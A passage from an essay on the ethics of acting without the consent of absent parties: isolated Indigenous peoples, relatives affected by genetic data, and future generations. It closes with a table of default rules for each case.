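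Under the no-contact principle, outsiders treat such avoidance as refusal and stay away unless the group approaches them. Brazil adopted the policy in 1987. For decades before that, government expeditions had drawn groups out with gifts, and many of the people then died of flu and measles. In Peru, about half of the Nahua died in the years after loggers made contact with them in 1984.

The UN human rights office's 2012 guidelines treat isolation as an exercise of self-determination. The 2016 American Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises a right to remain isolated. Neither is a binding treaty, but the principle gained legal force in March 2025, when the Inter-American Court of Human Rights published a judgment holding Ecuador responsible for failing to protect the Tagaeri and Taromenane. The court said that states must take precautions for such peoples even when the effects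 of a project such as oil drilling are scientifically uncertain.

The anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert Walker argued against the principle in the journal *Science* in 2015. They thought small isolated groups were unlikely to survive for long, and that loggers, miners or missionaries would reach many of them anyway without bringing a doctor. They argued that a prepared team that stayed for months could prevent most of the deaths. They also believed these people stay hidden largely because they fear being killed or enslaved, and that most would choose contact if they knew it was safe.

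The last point is a form of idealisation. Mill's remedy of giving people the facts and letting them decide isn't available, because nobody can tell an isolated group anything without making contact, and even asking them a question could start an epidemic. Their fear of outsiders may also be justified. In 2014 a group came out of the forest on the Brazilian side of the border with Peru and described attackers who had shot at them and burned their houses.

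In reply to the medical argument, defenders of the principle point out that much of the protection can happen outside the boundary. Governments can vaccinate neighbouring villages and keep loggers out. Medical teams should be ready if a group comes forward, as that one did in 2014, when they treated the visitors for flu. Brazil also makes exceptions. In 2019 officials contacted a band of Korubo because they feared a violent conflict with the neighbouring Matis.

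This reply is convincing as long as governments keep intruders out. Where they don't, Hill and Walker are right that the group may be contacted anyway, without doctors present. The principle also treats a whole group as having one will. A woman dying in childbirth may never have refused a midwife, but nobody can ask her without approaching everyone else.

### Relatives who never took the test

Suppose Joan takes a genetic test and learns that she has inherited a harmful variant of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer. Her result raises her sister's estimated chance of carrying a harmful variant in BRCA1 or a second gene, BRCA2, from perhaps 1 in 400 to about 1 in 2. The sister did not consent to any of this and may prefer not to know.

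Joan can at least telephone her sister, but she has many more relatives she couldn't name. If every couple in her family for four generations had k children, she would have 8(k − 1)k³ third cousins, which comes to 64 for two children each and 432 for three.

A distant cousin's DNA can identify a person. In 2018 California police uploaded a murderer's DNA profile to GEDmatch, a public genealogy website, and found some of his distant relatives. They built family trees from those matches, which led them to Joseph DeAngelo, a former policeman known as the Golden State Killer. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated that year that about 60 per cent of searches for Americans of European descent, in a database of 1.3 million people, would find a third cousin or closer relative. Most of the people such a search could identify had never sent anyone a DNA sample.

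Giving every relative a veto would be unworkable. If each of Joan's 432 third cousins independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that at least one would object would be about 99 per cent. A veto would also let her cousins stop her from learning about her own body.

Courts have given relatives a narrower claim. In 2003 Iceland's Supreme Court let a woman keep her dead father's medical records out of a national database. She could object on her own behalf, though not on his, because the records might reveal hereditary traits that she shared. In an English case decided in 2020, a man with Huntington's disease had refused to let doctors tell his pregnant daughter about it, and she had a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it. The High Court held that the doctors had a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against his confidentiality, but that they had not breached that duty by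 keeping quiet.

It makes sense to distinguish uses of the data. Joan's treatment depends on her result, and her relatives' discomfort is a poor reason to deny it to her. Publishing her genome, or opening it to police searches, affects her relatives more and helps her less. In 2019 GEDmatch excluded users from most police searches unless they opted in. This let users choose for themselves, but a user who opts in still exposes cousins who were never asked.

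### People who don't exist yet

Joan's third cousins already have views, even if she can't find out what they are, but someone who will be born in 2200 has none yet. That future person has also written no letters and made no commitments, so neither of Enoch's concerns gives an actor any guidance.

There is also no fixed set of future people whose standards a planner could try to predict. Derek Parfit pointed out that a large policy, on energy for example, affects who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations it changes who exists. People alive now will also influence what later generations find intrusive. Children who grow up with cameras in every room may consider very little surveillance intrusive, but that would be a perverse reason to install the cameras.

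Suppose a dirty energy policy leaves a woman in 2200 with a toxin in her blood. Parfit drew the troubling conclusion that someone like her can't complain that a cleaner policy would have been better for her, because under that policy she would never have been born. A boundary rule has an advantage here because it compares the toxin's effect on her with a threshold, not with another life she might have had. The philosopher James Woodward defended a similar view about rights in 1986. Parfit had suggested that people who are glad to be alive might waive such rights. But a waiver in 2200 comes too late to guide a power company in 2026, which can't know that she will give it.

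Some governments appoint a representative for future generations. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner who can advise public bodies and review their decisions but can't veto them. The commissioner opposed a new motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. Another representative could have argued that people in 2060 would want the road and the jobs it brought. Neither would have been reporting a standard that future people had set. A guardian for a woman with dementia can at least watch her face and learn that he was wrong, but a representative can't see how people who aren't born yet react.

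In 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court found part of the national climate law unconstitutional. It held that the state has a duty to protect future generations, but that people who don't yet exist have no fundamental rights. The complainants who won were living people, many of them young, whose future freedom the law put at risk.

### Choosing a default

An actor who can't consult the protected party needs a default, which could be to forbid the act, permit it, apply the common standard, or let an appointed guardian decide. The best choice depends on what evidence the party left, whether it can object later, and whether anyone could then undo the act.

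| Absent party | Default | What can displace it |
|---|---|---|
| Dead, with instructions | Follow the instructions | Evidence of a later change of mind |
| Dead, without instructions | Common standard | Evidence of the person's commitments |
| Isolated people | Forbid contact | The group approaches, or outsiders have already brought disease or violence |
| Unidentified relatives | Common standard for each use of the data | An objection from a relative who comes forward, if it burdens others little |
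| Future people | Common standard, with a guardian to argue for it | Their own decision, if the act can still be undone |

A default ban on contact suits isolated peoples because they can end it themselves by leaving the forest, and because waiting another year is usually a smaller mistake than starting an epidemic. A similar ban on affecting future people without their permission would be unworkable, since almost everything anyone builds or burns affects them and they can't consent to any of it.

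A general permission works best when the people affected can find out what happened and stop it. The dead can't, which is why Sora's default depended on vigilant estates and offered nothing to people without an estate. Deemed consent to organ donation is easier to defend, because a nurse checks the register and talks to the family before anyone operates. Its supporters also often cite the patients waiting for organs. Those patients' need is a good reason to ask everyone to decide while they are alive, but it isn't evidence of what a person who said nothing wanted. If that need were enough to justify taking organs, it would also justify overriding a registered refusal.

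The common standard suits relatives because there are too many of them to consult and their own standards will conflict. It suits future people because they have no standards yet, but almost everyone who has ever lived has objected to being poisoned, so a planner can assume they will too without guessing their other preferences. It also helps to leave them a choice. French law requires the country's planned underground store for nuclear waste to remain reversible for at least a hundred years, so that later generations can change the plan or take the waste out. In the meantime, they will have to guard and maintain the store, which is a burden they didn't choose.

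A guardian is most useful where nobody else would speak for the absent party, provided the guardian gains nothing by agreeing. That condition is a reason not to leave control of a dead singer's voice entirely to heirs who collect the royalties. A guardian for future people should be able to demand reasons and delay irreversible decisions, but not consent on their behalf.
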